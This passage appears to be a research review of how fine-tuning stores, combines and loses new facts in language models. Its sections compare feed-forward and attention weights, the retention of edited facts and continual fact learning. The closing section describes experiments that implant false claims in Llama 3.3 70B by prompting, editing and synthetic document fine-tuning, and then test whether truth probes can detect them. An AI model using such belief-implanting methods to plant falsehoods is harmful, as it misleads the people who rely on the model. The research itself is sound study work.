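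With a single-fact question, the answer has formed by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. They never learn to look up that fact, but they have to when it is the second step of a two-hop question. The researchers then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four and ran the input through them twice. The second pass could use the same stored facts as the first, and the model succeeded on all kinds of two-hop question.

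The model learned all these facts in the same run, so the failure was not caused by learning some of them late. The result also matches what Balesni and colleagues found in large models. Those models can combine a new first fact with a pretrained second fact, which they may well have used in longer inferences during pretraining, but they have had no such practice with a new second fact.

### Why Feng and colleagues found success

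Feng and colleagues found that OLMo-7B could draw conclusions from new facts fairly reliably, while Dai and colleagues found that models mostly failed to. The two studies measured success differently. Feng and colleagues checked only where the right answer ranked among 20 candidates. Dai and colleagues, in their large runs, counted an answer only if the model's whole output matched a correct one.

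The two studies also used different facts. Feng and colleagues paired 20 new facts with pretrained ones about well-known cities. Dai and colleagues used pairs in which both facts were new and about obscure proteins and drugs, and they trained on 1,000 facts at once.

Learning rates may also have contributed, since OLMo drew conclusions most reliably at a low rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Dai and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the small runs, including those with full fine-tuning, and 1 × 10⁻⁴ with LoRA in the large runs.

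The experiments by Balesni and colleagues help separate these causes. For their questions about invented people and real programming languages, they tuned the learning rate carefully, as Feng and colleagues did, but scored the answers the model gave. The model answered about 20% of the questions correctly. It knew the pretrained fact about 65% of the time, so if it can succeed only when it knows that fact, it answered roughly 31% of the questions it could have. That is close to Shi's 30%, and much less impressive than one would expect from the ranks.

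When both facts were new, accuracy was at chance. In preliminary tests, differences in learning rate, number of epochs and paraphrasing didn't explain the contrast. It therefore seems to matter a great deal whether one of the facts comes from pretraining. The scoring probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement.

Feng and colleagues found that OLMo could use a new fact as the second step, to name the mayor of a landmark's city. This is still hard to explain, because it should fail under Zhang and colleagues' account. The right name didn't always rank first, though, so the model may often have failed to give it as its answer. Scoring the mayor questions by the model's written answers, and the biomedical questions by how the right drug ranks in a fixed list, would show how far the two studies really disagree.

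## Feed-forward or attention weights: which take up new facts

The depth of a stored fact affects how the model can use it, but at any depth the fact could be in feed-forward or attention weights. Within attention, queries and keys only set the attention pattern, while the value and output matrices can carry content, for example by turning a vector for "France" into one that favours "Paris". So fine-tuning may have put a new fact into attention weights even if the attention patterns are unchanged.

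### Room for facts in either kind of weight

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how many facts each kind of weight can hold. An associative memory returns a stored output for each input, and a single matrix can serve as one:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Here e₁ is the vector of the first subject, u₁ is the vector of its answer, and so on for N facts. All the vectors have length 1 and d random entries. If the model multiplies W by e₁ and compares the result with every possible answer, the right answer scores about 1. The other facts add noise because two random vectors overlap by about 1/√d. One other fact changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d, up or down, and N of them together change it by about √N/d. This noise is small when N is well below d², the number of entries in the matrix.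 With d = 4,096 and N = 100,000, the typical noise is about 0.08.

A matrix or a feed-forward layer can store a number of facts proportional to its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do much better, because the weights must hold the information in each fact. For example, a fact with eight equally likely answers contains three bits.

Nichani and colleagues then proved that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can store facts in either one. The model's task is to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. In both cases, the attention layer's queries and keys pick out the two relevant tokens. If attention stores the facts, its value and output matrices turn the subject into a mixture of all its attributes and the relation into a mixture of all its possible answers. The right answer scores highest because it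 is in both mixtures, much as in the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. If the feed-forward layer stores the facts, attention only passes on the subject and the relation, and the feed-forward layer maps each combination to its answer.

Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. On 1,024 facts (32 subjects with 32 relations each), Nichani and colleagues could trade feed-forward parameters for attention parameters and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as attention was large enough to find the relevant tokens. Across many model shapes, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to total parameters, so a model can apparently store facts in both kinds of weights at once.

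If the capacity to store facts is also proportional to parameter count in large models, feed-forward layers have about two thirds of that capacity, because they have about two thirds of the parameters. That is a reason to expect them to store many new facts, but capacity doesn't determine where training stores a particular fact.

### New facts that overwrite old ones

Experiments by Zucchet and colleagues suggest that new facts are stored mainly in the feed-forward layers. They pretrained an 8-layer model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it only on biographies of new people. The model's recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The loss on the original people rose to nearly that of a model with no information about individuals,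 although the model still got some of their details right.

The attention patterns stayed very stable, including how strongly the model attended to the name when it predicted a birthplace or employer. This suggests that a loss of attention to names was not the cause.

The other possibility was damage to the stored associations. To see whether this could happen without attention, the researchers trained a network with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons to map 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. When they then trained it on new pairs, the same early collapse occurred.

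A memory with two weights, w, can show how this happens. Suppose it gives a person with key k the score w·k, where a positive score means the person was born in Shanghai and a negative one means Cairo. Ana, who was born in Shanghai, has the key (1, 0) and should score 1. Ben, a new person born in Cairo, has the similar key (0.8, 0.6) and should score −1.

| Stage | Weights w | Ana's score | Ben's score |
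|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| After training on Ben alone | (−0.44, −1.08) | −0.44 | −1 |
| After training on both | (1, −3) | 1 | −1 |

Before fine-tuning, the memory already places Ben in Shanghai with some confidence, because his key resembles Ana's. Training on Ben alone adds a multiple of his key to the weights until his score is right. Since the keys overlap, this also changes Ana's score, and the memory now places her in Cairo. The memory can store both facts, but training finds weights that fit both only if Ana is in the training data too.

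Zucchet and colleagues observed the same kind of false confidence in their language model. As soon as it started learning facts about people in its training data, it started making confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen. Fine-tuning then had to correct these predictions as well as add the new facts, which requires larger changes to the weights than adding the facts alone.

Replaying biographies of the original people during fine-tuning helped the model recover old knowledge and reduced how much it had lost by the end, but didn't prevent the initial drop. The large errors on new people may dominate the first updates, and the replayed biographies may have an effect only after the drop has begun.

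Further training on people the model already partly knew was much less harmful. In one run, 120,000 of the 128,000 people appeared only rarely in pretraining, and the model knew about half of their details. Fine-tuning on those people raised that share to almost 70% without a sudden drop. So the collapse seems to come from adding new keys, not from further training itself.

There is strong evidence, at least in this small model, that fine-tuning left the attention patterns unchanged, but weaker evidence that the new facts went into feed-forward weights. Attention's value and output matrices also form an associative memory, so interference between facts stored there could look much the same. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of attention patterns ignore the values.

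### When fine-tuning changes where the model looks

Attention patterns can change when fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied fine-tuning on questions about facts from pretraining in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. Training on questions about poorly known facts made the model worse at answering questions about other facts, even though all the training answers were correct.

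They explain this with a transformer that has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, so the value matrix has to store all the facts. When asked about somebody's occupation, the model can use what it has stored about that person. It can also take a shortcut and use only the question words, which favour common occupations such as "actor". For each training question, the attention scores change roughly like this:

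change in attention to the subject ∝ usefulness of the subject − usefulness of the question words

A token is useful here if the content the model reads from it would correct the current prediction. The subject is more useful, and gets more attention, when the model has stored the fact strongly. If the fact is stored only weakly, the question words are more useful, and attention shifts to them from the subject.

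The update affects other facts because every question about an occupation contains the same question words. Raising the attention score of those words for one obscure actor also lowers the share of attention that goes to the name in questions about everyone else, and this effect can add up over many updates.

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the share of attention on the subject from 73% to 27% (invented numbers), and the rest goes to the question words. Each answer's score is its stored strength times the attention on its source.

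| Answer | Source | Stored strength | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer for a famous person | Subject | 10 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Right answer for an obscure person | Subject | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| "Actor" | Question words | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The model still answers correctly for the famous person but now labels the obscure one an actor. The value matrix hasn't changed, so the correct fact about the obscure person is still in the model, which would output it again if the attention pattern returned to normal.

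Training may favour the shortcut from the start. Nichani and colleagues proved that, if there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified attention model trained from scratch first learns to predict from the relation alone. At that stage it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. It learns to use the subject only later.

Ghosal and colleagues tested their explanation on real questions about countries, sports and occupations. For fine-tuning, they used only questions with the most common answers (USA, soccer and actor) and split them by how popular their subjects were on Wikipedia. The test questions had other answers, so repeating a training answer wouldn't help. Accuracy was 44.5% after fine-tuning on the popular half, 37.4% after fine-tuning on the obscure half, and 20.1% without fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned models did about equally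 well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap appeared on less popular ones. In Llama 2 7B, the model trained on popular subjects also attended more to the subject. This fits the explanation, but the researchers didn't alter the attention patterns to check whether these caused the difference in accuracy.

Zucchet and colleagues' results may be consistent with this. Their model was trained on new people's biographies in the same format as before, so its existing attention patterns still suited the text. Ghosal and colleagues' models had to learn which words matter in questions. Fine-tuning may therefore have little effect on attention patterns when it adds facts in a familiar format, and more when it teaches a new one.

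### When question practice gives access to stored facts

Training a model on questions can also help it retrieve facts that the questions never mention. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) prove when this works for a simplified model with attention and a feed-forward layer.

In pretraining, each sentence contains irrelevant context, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. The relation phrases, such as "was born in", "hails from" and "is a native of", all mean the same thing. Frequent facts appear with K different phrases and rare facts with only one. Attention learns to ignore the context, and the feed-forward layer learns to predict the answer from the subject and the phrase.

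A question contains the subject and a new token that marks the question format, but no relation phrase, so at first the model lacks part of the input it needs to retrieve the answer. Fine-tuning on questions about some of the frequent facts makes the format token activate the same neurons as the relation phrases. The token can then replace a relation phrase, even in questions about facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

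This works only if the practice questions involve enough of the phrases. For n practice questions and R phrases in total, the error on the remaining facts is at most

R · exp(−nK² / 2R²)

provided that n is large enough relative to R and the theorem's other conditions hold. With 20 phrases and 200 questions, the limit is about 4% if each frequent fact appeared with five phrases. With two phrases per fact, it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If nK is too small relative to R, the model may continue to get a substantial share of the questions wrong although it has stored the answers.

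The theorem also covers rare facts, which the model saw with only one phrase. The practice questions don't have to mention such a fact, as long as they link the question format to the phrase it appeared with. Low-rank fine-tuning can do this too, because the required change is mostly the same for every question, but the proof then needs far more examples. Training for too long can undo the benefit by tying the format token to the particular answers in the practice questions.

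Xu and Chen found the same trends when they pretrained GPT-2 on films and their directors. Accuracy on new questions rose with both the number of phrasings in pretraining and the number of practice questions. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions about capitals. It answered 26.4% of the test questions correctly after practice with frequently viewed places and 20.9% after practice with rarely viewed ones.

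These proofs can't show which weights would store new facts in a real model, because their assumptions largely determine where facts are stored. Ghosal and colleagues' model has no feed-forward layer, so facts have to be in the value matrix, while Xu and Chen's has no value matrix, so they have to be in the feed-forward layer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) goes further and assumes a complete feed-forward store, with three neurons for every pair of subject and answer, that stays frozen during fine-tuning.

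### Facts written inside the rounding error

To compare the two kinds of weights directly, researchers can let only one of them change. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, did this under an unusual constraint. Developers often release models with 4-bit weights, which means that they round each weight to one of 16 levels. If neighbouring levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. Liu and colleagues let each weight move only within its own interval, so that rounding the updated model again gives back the released file. The new weights are

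W = Ŵ + M · tanh(s · BAᵀ)

where Ŵ holds the rounded weights and M the distance each weight may move. A and B are small trainable matrices, as in LoRA, and s is a constant. Because tanh is always between −1 and 1, no weight can leave its interval.

They applied this to different parts of Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model, using invented facts. The table shows how many of these facts each part recalled and how much information it absorbed per million trainable parameters. Each feed-forward layer has two input matrices, one of which is a gate, and one output matrix.

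| Weights allowed to change | Facts recalled | Bits per million trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward input matrices | 32.1% | 130 |
| All feed-forward matrices | 43.7% | 118 |
| All attention matrices | 25.3% | 117 |
| Feed-forward, last nine layers | 13.5% | 113 |
| Feed-forward output matrices | 8.9% | 72 |
| Feed-forward, first nine layers | 5.8% | 49 |
| Feed-forward, middle ten layers | 6.0% | 46 |

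Attention weights learned almost exactly as many facts per trainable parameter as the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers recalled more facts in total, but they had 44.0 million trainable parameters, compared with 25.7 million for attention.

Depth made a bigger difference. The late feed-forward layers did much better than the early and middle ones, whose recall was no better than the 6.5% expected from guessing. The output matrices, which ROME edits, also did poorly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the best place to write a new fact differs from where researchers can find and edit an old one.

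The constraint may explain part of this pattern. The middle layers had the largest share of weights at their limits (16.6%), so they might have stored more if those weights could have changed more. Changing all the feed-forward layers also worked far better than changing any third of them, perhaps because no third could change enough alone. These results are therefore weak evidence about where ordinary fine-tuning would store the same facts.

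The researchers then used 291 real facts that the model didn't know, mostly about drug approvals, lottery draws and rocket launches. They asked 507 direct questions and another 73 meant to require two of the facts.

| Weights allowed to change | Direct questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 79.8% | 1.4% |
| Feed-forward | 90.0% | 13.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 9.2% |

The model still answered four fifths of the direct questions when its feed-forward weights were frozen, so attention weights can evidently store new facts in a real model as well as in theory. But it answered only about one of the 73 two-hop questions, compared with about ten when the feed-forward weights changed instead. Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of which weights to train affects what kind of knowledge the model acquires.

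The two-hop questions are a poor basis for that conclusion. They go from a medical condition to a drug, then to the drug's active ingredient. The 9.2% in the last row is close to the 6.8% reported for the first version of the training text, which the researchers reject as a test of composition. In that version, 324 of the 432 sentences about medicines name the condition and the ingredient together, so a model could link them without using the drug. No sentence leads from the condition to the drug, and the trained models got that step right only 4–8% of the time. If the table comes from this version, as seems likely, the gap may show that feed-forward weights are better at storing looser associations, rather than that they support two-step reasoning.

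For a corrected version, the researchers added a sentence stating the missing step for each drug. They then compared these new facts with pretrained facts about people's countries of birth and those countries' capitals. The percentages below include only chains where the model knew both individual facts.

| Model | Two new facts | Two pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.8% | 42.5% |
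| Qwen3-4B | 94.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.6% | 34.4% |

Balesni and colleagues found the opposite, since their models couldn't combine two new facts at all without writing out the intermediate step. The correction may have left in sentences that name the condition and the ingredient together, which would let the model get the answer directly. The pretrained chains also have a strong wrong answer, because the models often named the person's birth city instead of the capital. So the comparison doesn't show that new facts are easier to combine than pretrained ones.

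### LoRA in attention or in feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers have a clearer advantage in tests with ordinary LoRA, which doesn't limit how much each weight can change. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B memorized phone-book entries and counterfactual statements better with LoRA only in the feed-forward layers than with LoRA only in attention, in every setting tested.

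*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports a similar result for whole documents. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer, and attention-only LoRA scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than feed-forward-only LoRA. Applying LoRA to attention as well as the feed-forward layers made little difference. For example, when the model answered questions about stories without seeing the text, it scored 0.207 with LoRA on the feed-forward layers alone and 0.208 with LoRA on both.

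Part of the advantage could come from size, since feed-forward matrices are larger and get more trainable parameters at the same rank. But the AI company Thinking Machines, in guidance excerpted on the annotation site Hypothesis, reports that attention-only LoRA does worse even when a higher rank gives it the same number of parameters. This finding makes size a less likely explanation, although it concerns fine-tuning in general rather than facts in particular. In the 4-bit experiments, by contrast, the two were nearly tied per parameter, but the constraint there may have held the feed-forward layers back.

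The best place for LoRA also depends on the model and the task. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) studied models that combine attention with recurrent layers and found that LoRA was most effective in attention. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA in attention alone raised accuracy on school maths problems from 29.7% to 39.8%. Solving such problems requires skills more than new facts, so this result doesn't contradict the memorization results.

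Attention-only LoRA usually changes both the attention patterns and the content that attention carries. To separate these effects, researchers could train only the query and key matrices in one model and only the value and output matrices in another. If attention stores new facts as content, the second model should learn them much better. Nief and colleagues found that the output matrix matters for recalling a new co-star, which is some evidence that attention stores facts this way.

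Even when LoRA changes only attention weights, much of the effect can show up in the feed-forward layers. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) applied LoRA to the query, key and value matrices, then intervened on each component's output. Feed-forward layers accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect on predictions and attention for 41.6%. The feed-forward weights hadn't changed, but those layers received the altered attention output through the residual stream. The experiments used general text, code and dialogue rather than isolated facts, but activation patching could lead researchers to wrongly locate a new fact in the feed-forward layers for the same reason.

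## Whether location explains why late-learned facts are lost more easily

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once. Suppose a model learns the new pope's name in one round and is then fine-tuned on customer-service conversations that never mention popes. It may lose the name but still know the capital of France. One possible reason is location. If the name is stored in only a few layers and the capital in many, changes to a few layers can remove the name but not the capital. But the two facts also differ in how often the model has seen them and in how they were worded, and either difference could matter more than location.

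### Edited facts compared with pretrained facts

The most direct evidence comes from edited facts. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited GPT-2 XL (48 layers) to give false answers for 50 facts it could previously recall. One edit, for example, made the model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. They left another 100 facts it could recall unedited. They then trained the edited models further in four ways: on web text, on new facts in the same short format as the edits, on classifying film reviews, and on following instructions. They removed training texts that shared key words with the tested facts, so the new data neither repeated nor contradicted them.

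Editing lowered recall of the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, and it stayed there through all four kinds of later training. Recall of the edited facts started at 100% but usually ended up lower than recall of the pretrained facts.

Low confidence doesn't explain the loss, because after ROME edits the model gave the new answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the pretrained answers. In the Windows Mobile example, the probability of "Apple" fell from 99.2% to 4.9% after 1.2 passes through the web text, and the model's top answer became "Intel" rather than the original "Microsoft".

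The loss also depended on the editing method. The table shows how many facts Llama 3 8B (32 layers) still recalled after instruction fine-tuning. The MALMEN method uses a second network to compute the weight changes.

| Editing method | Edited layers | Edited facts recalled | Pretrained facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6 | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 1 | 63.4% | 83.1% |
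| MALMEN | 27–32 | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts, except in GPT-2 XL when the later training consisted of new facts in the format of the edits. ROME edits outlasted the other methods' edits after that kind of training but not after the other three kinds. ROME wrote its edits into layer 6 every time, so location alone can't explain why they outlasted the others after only one kind of training.

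### Keeping later training away from the edit

To test whether a fact's location affects how easily it is lost, Wen and Zhang changed which layers of GPT-2 XL the later training could update. In one experiment, they wrote edits into layer 10 and then trained only five neighbouring layers at a time. The model forgot the most edits when these five layers were centred on layer 10, while its recall of pretrained facts was about the same whichever five layers were trained. In another experiment, they wrote edits into layer 1 and trained only the layers above 10, 20, 30 or 40. The model kept more edits when training was limited to higher layers, and when only layers above 40 changed, it recalled edited and pretrained facts equally well.

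This supports the idea that a fact is fragile if the model stores it in only one place. Wen and Zhang suggest this explanation.

However, the model lost almost none of the pretrained facts even when all layers changed, so the five-layer test had little chance of showing where those facts are vulnerable. The cut-off test also points to a second cause. Layer 1 stayed frozen in all four versions, yet the model lost more edits when the cut-off was lower. Later training can evidently make an edit ineffective without changing the layer that stores it, probably by changing the layers that process that layer's output.

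In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker effect of location in Llama 2 7B. They used AlphaEdit, a method that limits its weight changes to directions that barely affect existing knowledge, and counted an edit as successful if the model preferred the new answer to the old one. They then trained either only the edited layers or only the other layers.

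| Layers trained after editing | Success with 100 edits | Success with 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Other layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% |

Training the other layers did nearly as much damage as training the edited ones. Cheng and colleagues also report that training all layers did far less damage, leaving success at 98.0% and 90.6%. But these figures are identical to those for GPT-2 XL in their main results. In the same results, Llama 2 scores only 48–66% after training all layers. The comparison with all layers therefore seems unreliable, as does their explanation that training fewer layers changes each of them more.

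### Why ordinary fine-tuning may be different

Wen and Zhang chose where to make each edit, and even their fine-tuning baseline changed only one matrix in one layer. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over many layers. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found that OLMo-7B could recall newly learned facts about mayors almost equally well using the changes in either its first 24 layers or its last 8. If facts are easier to lose when the changes that store them are concentrated in one place, facts like these should last longer than ROME edits.

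Spreading an edit across layers doesn't always help it last. MEMIT divides each edit among layers 3 to 8 of GPT-2 XL, but its edits didn't last as well as ROME's. Wen and Zhang attribute this to MEMIT writing ten facts at once, which changes the model more.

Some evidence suggests that how widely a fact learned by training is spread across layers affects how well it is retained. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) mixed random or generic text into fine-tuning, which greatly reduced later forgetting. The better-retained facts also became readable in earlier and more varied layers. But this is a correlation, because mixing in other text changes more than location and may have protected the facts in some other way.

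### Writing facts into shallow, middle and deep layers

Fine-tuning could keep damaging older facts if it stores them in layers that it also changes heavily for every later fact. In *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how this damage depends on layer depth. The paper introduces a memory system, but an appendix tests ordinary weight updates in Qwen3.5-2B, a 24-layer model. They applied LoRA to the attention components of the first, middle or last eight layers, with 835,584 trainable parameters in each case.

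They wrote 19,086 facts in sequences of up to 512, with eight training steps per fact. Right after writing each fact, they tested it with its original question and a paraphrase, then asked about an unrelated fact.

| Trained layers | Original question | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.89% | 51.57% | 94.40% | 63.08% |
| 9–16 | 63.15% | 60.06% | 92.70% | 69.33% |
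| 17–24 | 64.81% | 63.64% | 74.60% | 67.34% |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three. Deeper layers gave better recall of new facts but disturbed unrelated ones more. Moving from the middle to the deep layers raised the score on the original question by only 1.7 points and lowered the score on the unrelated fact by 18.1 points.

The disturbance to the unrelated fact may be larger than measured, because training also rewarded the right answer to the same question used to test it. Shi and colleagues also tested each new fact immediately, so the results don't show how long it lasted. Deep layers might be a bad place to write facts because doing so damages other facts, even if the facts stored there aren't fragile themselves.

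*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found better results from changing only the middle layers, but the difference was small. After LoRA training of OLMo2-13B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on one set of instructions was 14.54 when only the middle layers changed, 14.65 when only one end of the network changed, and 14.70 when all layers changed. The middle-layer figure was closest to the original model's.

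### The effect of what the model learns next

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a new LoRA update for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next. They trained one version of the model on the same statement of each fact in two formats, and another on 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the version trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for the version trained on varied examples.

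Varied wording might have made each fact more durable, or it might have made each new update less harmful to the facts already there. To separate these effects, the researchers taught the model one original fact followed by ten later ones, and chose the wording of the original and the later facts independently. They did this for 24 original facts, with three random seeds each. The table shows accuracy on the original fact after the model had been taught the ten later ones.

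| Original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average, while varying the original had no clear effect (−2.4 points, 95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1).

If fragility depended mainly on how the model stored the original fact, we would expect the training data for that fact to matter more. But O'Neill and colleagues didn't measure where the facts were stored, and both kinds of data may have put them in similar places. They also didn't control the size of the updates. Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than training for 24 steps on varied examples, which may have caused part of the forgetting.

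### Other explanations

The first alternative to location as an explanation is how many times the model saw each fact. A pretrained fact may have appeared thousands of times before later training began. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), OLMo-7B gained most from its first exposure to a new fact, but later exposures each added a fairly constant amount. A frequent fact could therefore weaken more before the model's answer changes.

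Evidence that frequency protects facts from being forgotten is mixed. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) finds that how often an entity appears in pretraining is the strongest predictor of whether a model learns or keeps updated knowledge about it, though the gains soon faded even for frequent entities. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a study of gene terminology, a term's frequency in the scientific literature didn't predict whether a model that knew it would lose it during fine-tuning, but terms in the fine-tuning data were 90% less likely to degrade.

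Timing may matter even if total exposure is the same. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) gave 135-million-parameter models one pass through a collection of music texts, but varied how much of it came during pretraining rather than afterwards. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Models that had seen more of the music texts in pretraining predicted them less well than the others before the chemistry training, but better after it. The researchers suggest that early exposure creates features specific to music, which chemistry texts don't activate and so don't change. This is a kind of location defined by directions in the weights rather than by layers. The experiment measured prediction of a whole subject area, and individual facts may behave differently.

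Varied wording is another possible explanation, which Wen and Zhang mention alongside concentration. O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that varied wording doesn't directly make facts more durable, at least with 24 examples per fact. Pretraining text varies far more than that, so variety could still matter at a larger scale.

A further possibility is that later updates overlap more with some facts than with others. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries 10,000 invented places are in. If the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 points. If they had random identifiers, it fell by only 2.1 points. In their model of this effect, the chance of losing a fact rises as the following ratio falls:

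m / (η · √(S/d))

Here m is the right answer's lead over the next-best one, η is the learning rate and d is the length of the vectors. S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact, so a hundred times as many new facts do no more harm if their overlap is a tenth as large.

A fine-tuned fact could be fragile because the next round of fine-tuning resembles the one that taught it. But the formula also predicts that a large lead protects a fact, and the ROME edits disappeared despite a very large lead. O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce overlap by training each LoRA update to use different input directions from earlier ones. Average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy on earlier facts hardly changed (46.7%, compared with 44.4%). This is a weak test because there was so little overlap to begin with.

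### Facts that are still stored but out of reach

The model may also lose access to a fact that remains in its weights. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability the model assigned to a statement of each fact, scaled so that 0 is the original model's value and 1 is the value right after learning. For example, if learning raised the log-probability from −40 to −10 and later training lowered it to −19.3, the score would be 0.69. The median score was also 0.69 across 54 cases where the model had learned from repeated statements and later failed every question about the fact. In 68.8% of its wrong answers to these questions, the model used content from a fact it had learned later.

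Part of the remaining gain may come from the style of the statement, and the researchers didn't show that the answers were recoverable. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* provides stronger evidence by restoring lost facts. It separates the change in an old fact's internal vector into two parts:

change in the vector = shift shared by all old facts + change specific to this fact

The shared shift favours the new answers, so it can hide the old ones without erasing what distinguishes them. In a small transformer, subtracting the shift's effect from the output scores removed the sudden collapse in recall and left only a slow decline.

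The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tested it on facts it had known before. Recall of the old facts fell, but removing the strongest direction from each weight update brought most of them back. Removing a random direction of the same size didn't help.

The shared shift can hide a fact regardless of which layer stores it. But the hidden facts in OLMo were learned in pretraining, so lost access alone can't explain why late-learned facts would be more fragile. Late-learned facts would also have to be easier to hide, which this experiment didn't test.

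### Separating location from exposure

Researchers could separate location from exposure by varying them independently. They could teach OLMo-7B invented facts by training one group of layers or all of them, and show each fact a few times or many times. Every fact would appear in the same number of wordings. They could then reset layers to confirm where the model had stored the facts. If later training changes the group of layers that holds the facts taught by training only that group, the location and exposure explanations predict different results.

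| Where the fact is stored | Exposures | If location matters | If exposure matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of layers | Few | Lost | Lost |
| One group of layers | Many | Lost | Kept |
| All layers | Few | Kept | Lost |
| All layers | Many | Kept | Kept |

The researchers would have to compare facts whose correct answers have the same lead over the next-best answer, since both more exposures and more trainable layers could increase that lead. They would also need to repeat the later training on a different group of layers, with the same total change to the weights. If location matters, facts concentrated outside those layers should last.

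Researchers could also test timing by inserting the same texts into pretraining and measuring every fact after the same amount of further training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows why the amount of further training must be equal. Documents inserted early in OLMo 2's training kept only 21% of their peak effect by the end, compared with 82% for late ones, because less training followed the late ones. The effects at the end were similar regardless of when the documents were inserted, which made it look as if the model had forgotten nothing.

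Finally, the researchers could remove the strongest direction from the later weight updates and test the lost facts again. If the concentrated facts came back as easily as the others, the later training would have hidden them rather than overwritten the layers that store them.

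## Whether internal states reveal that a fact was learned late

A model that learned the new pope's name in fine-tuning may answer "Leo XIV" as readily as it names Paris as the capital of France, but the activations behind the two answers could still differ. If they do, a researcher could use them to recognize a fine-tuned fact without knowing which weights store it. The model might also be able to detect the difference, and could then learn to rely less on recently added facts.

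### Ordinary truth probes

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models represent implanted false claims the way they represent true ones. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (80 layers). They sorted the claims into four categories by plausibility.

| Category | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |
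| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Before Knowledge Cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of recent events in the training data |
| After Knowledge Cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

The researchers implanted each claim by prompting, editing and synthetic document fine-tuning. For prompting, another language model wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For editing, they split the description of each claim into single-sentence facts and then used AlphaEdit.

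They then trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the claims. Each statement put a real entity in a category, for example calling a Colombian airline a company (true) or an artist (false). The probe read the vector at the last token after layer 35, a little under halfway through the model.

The researchers tested the probe on multiple-choice questions with two answers, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the truth. They gave the probe each question twice, once with each answer appended. A claim passed on a question if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false. Claims implanted by prompting and by synthetic document fine-tuning usually passed, except for the most egregious ones. The researchers don't report the same success for editing.

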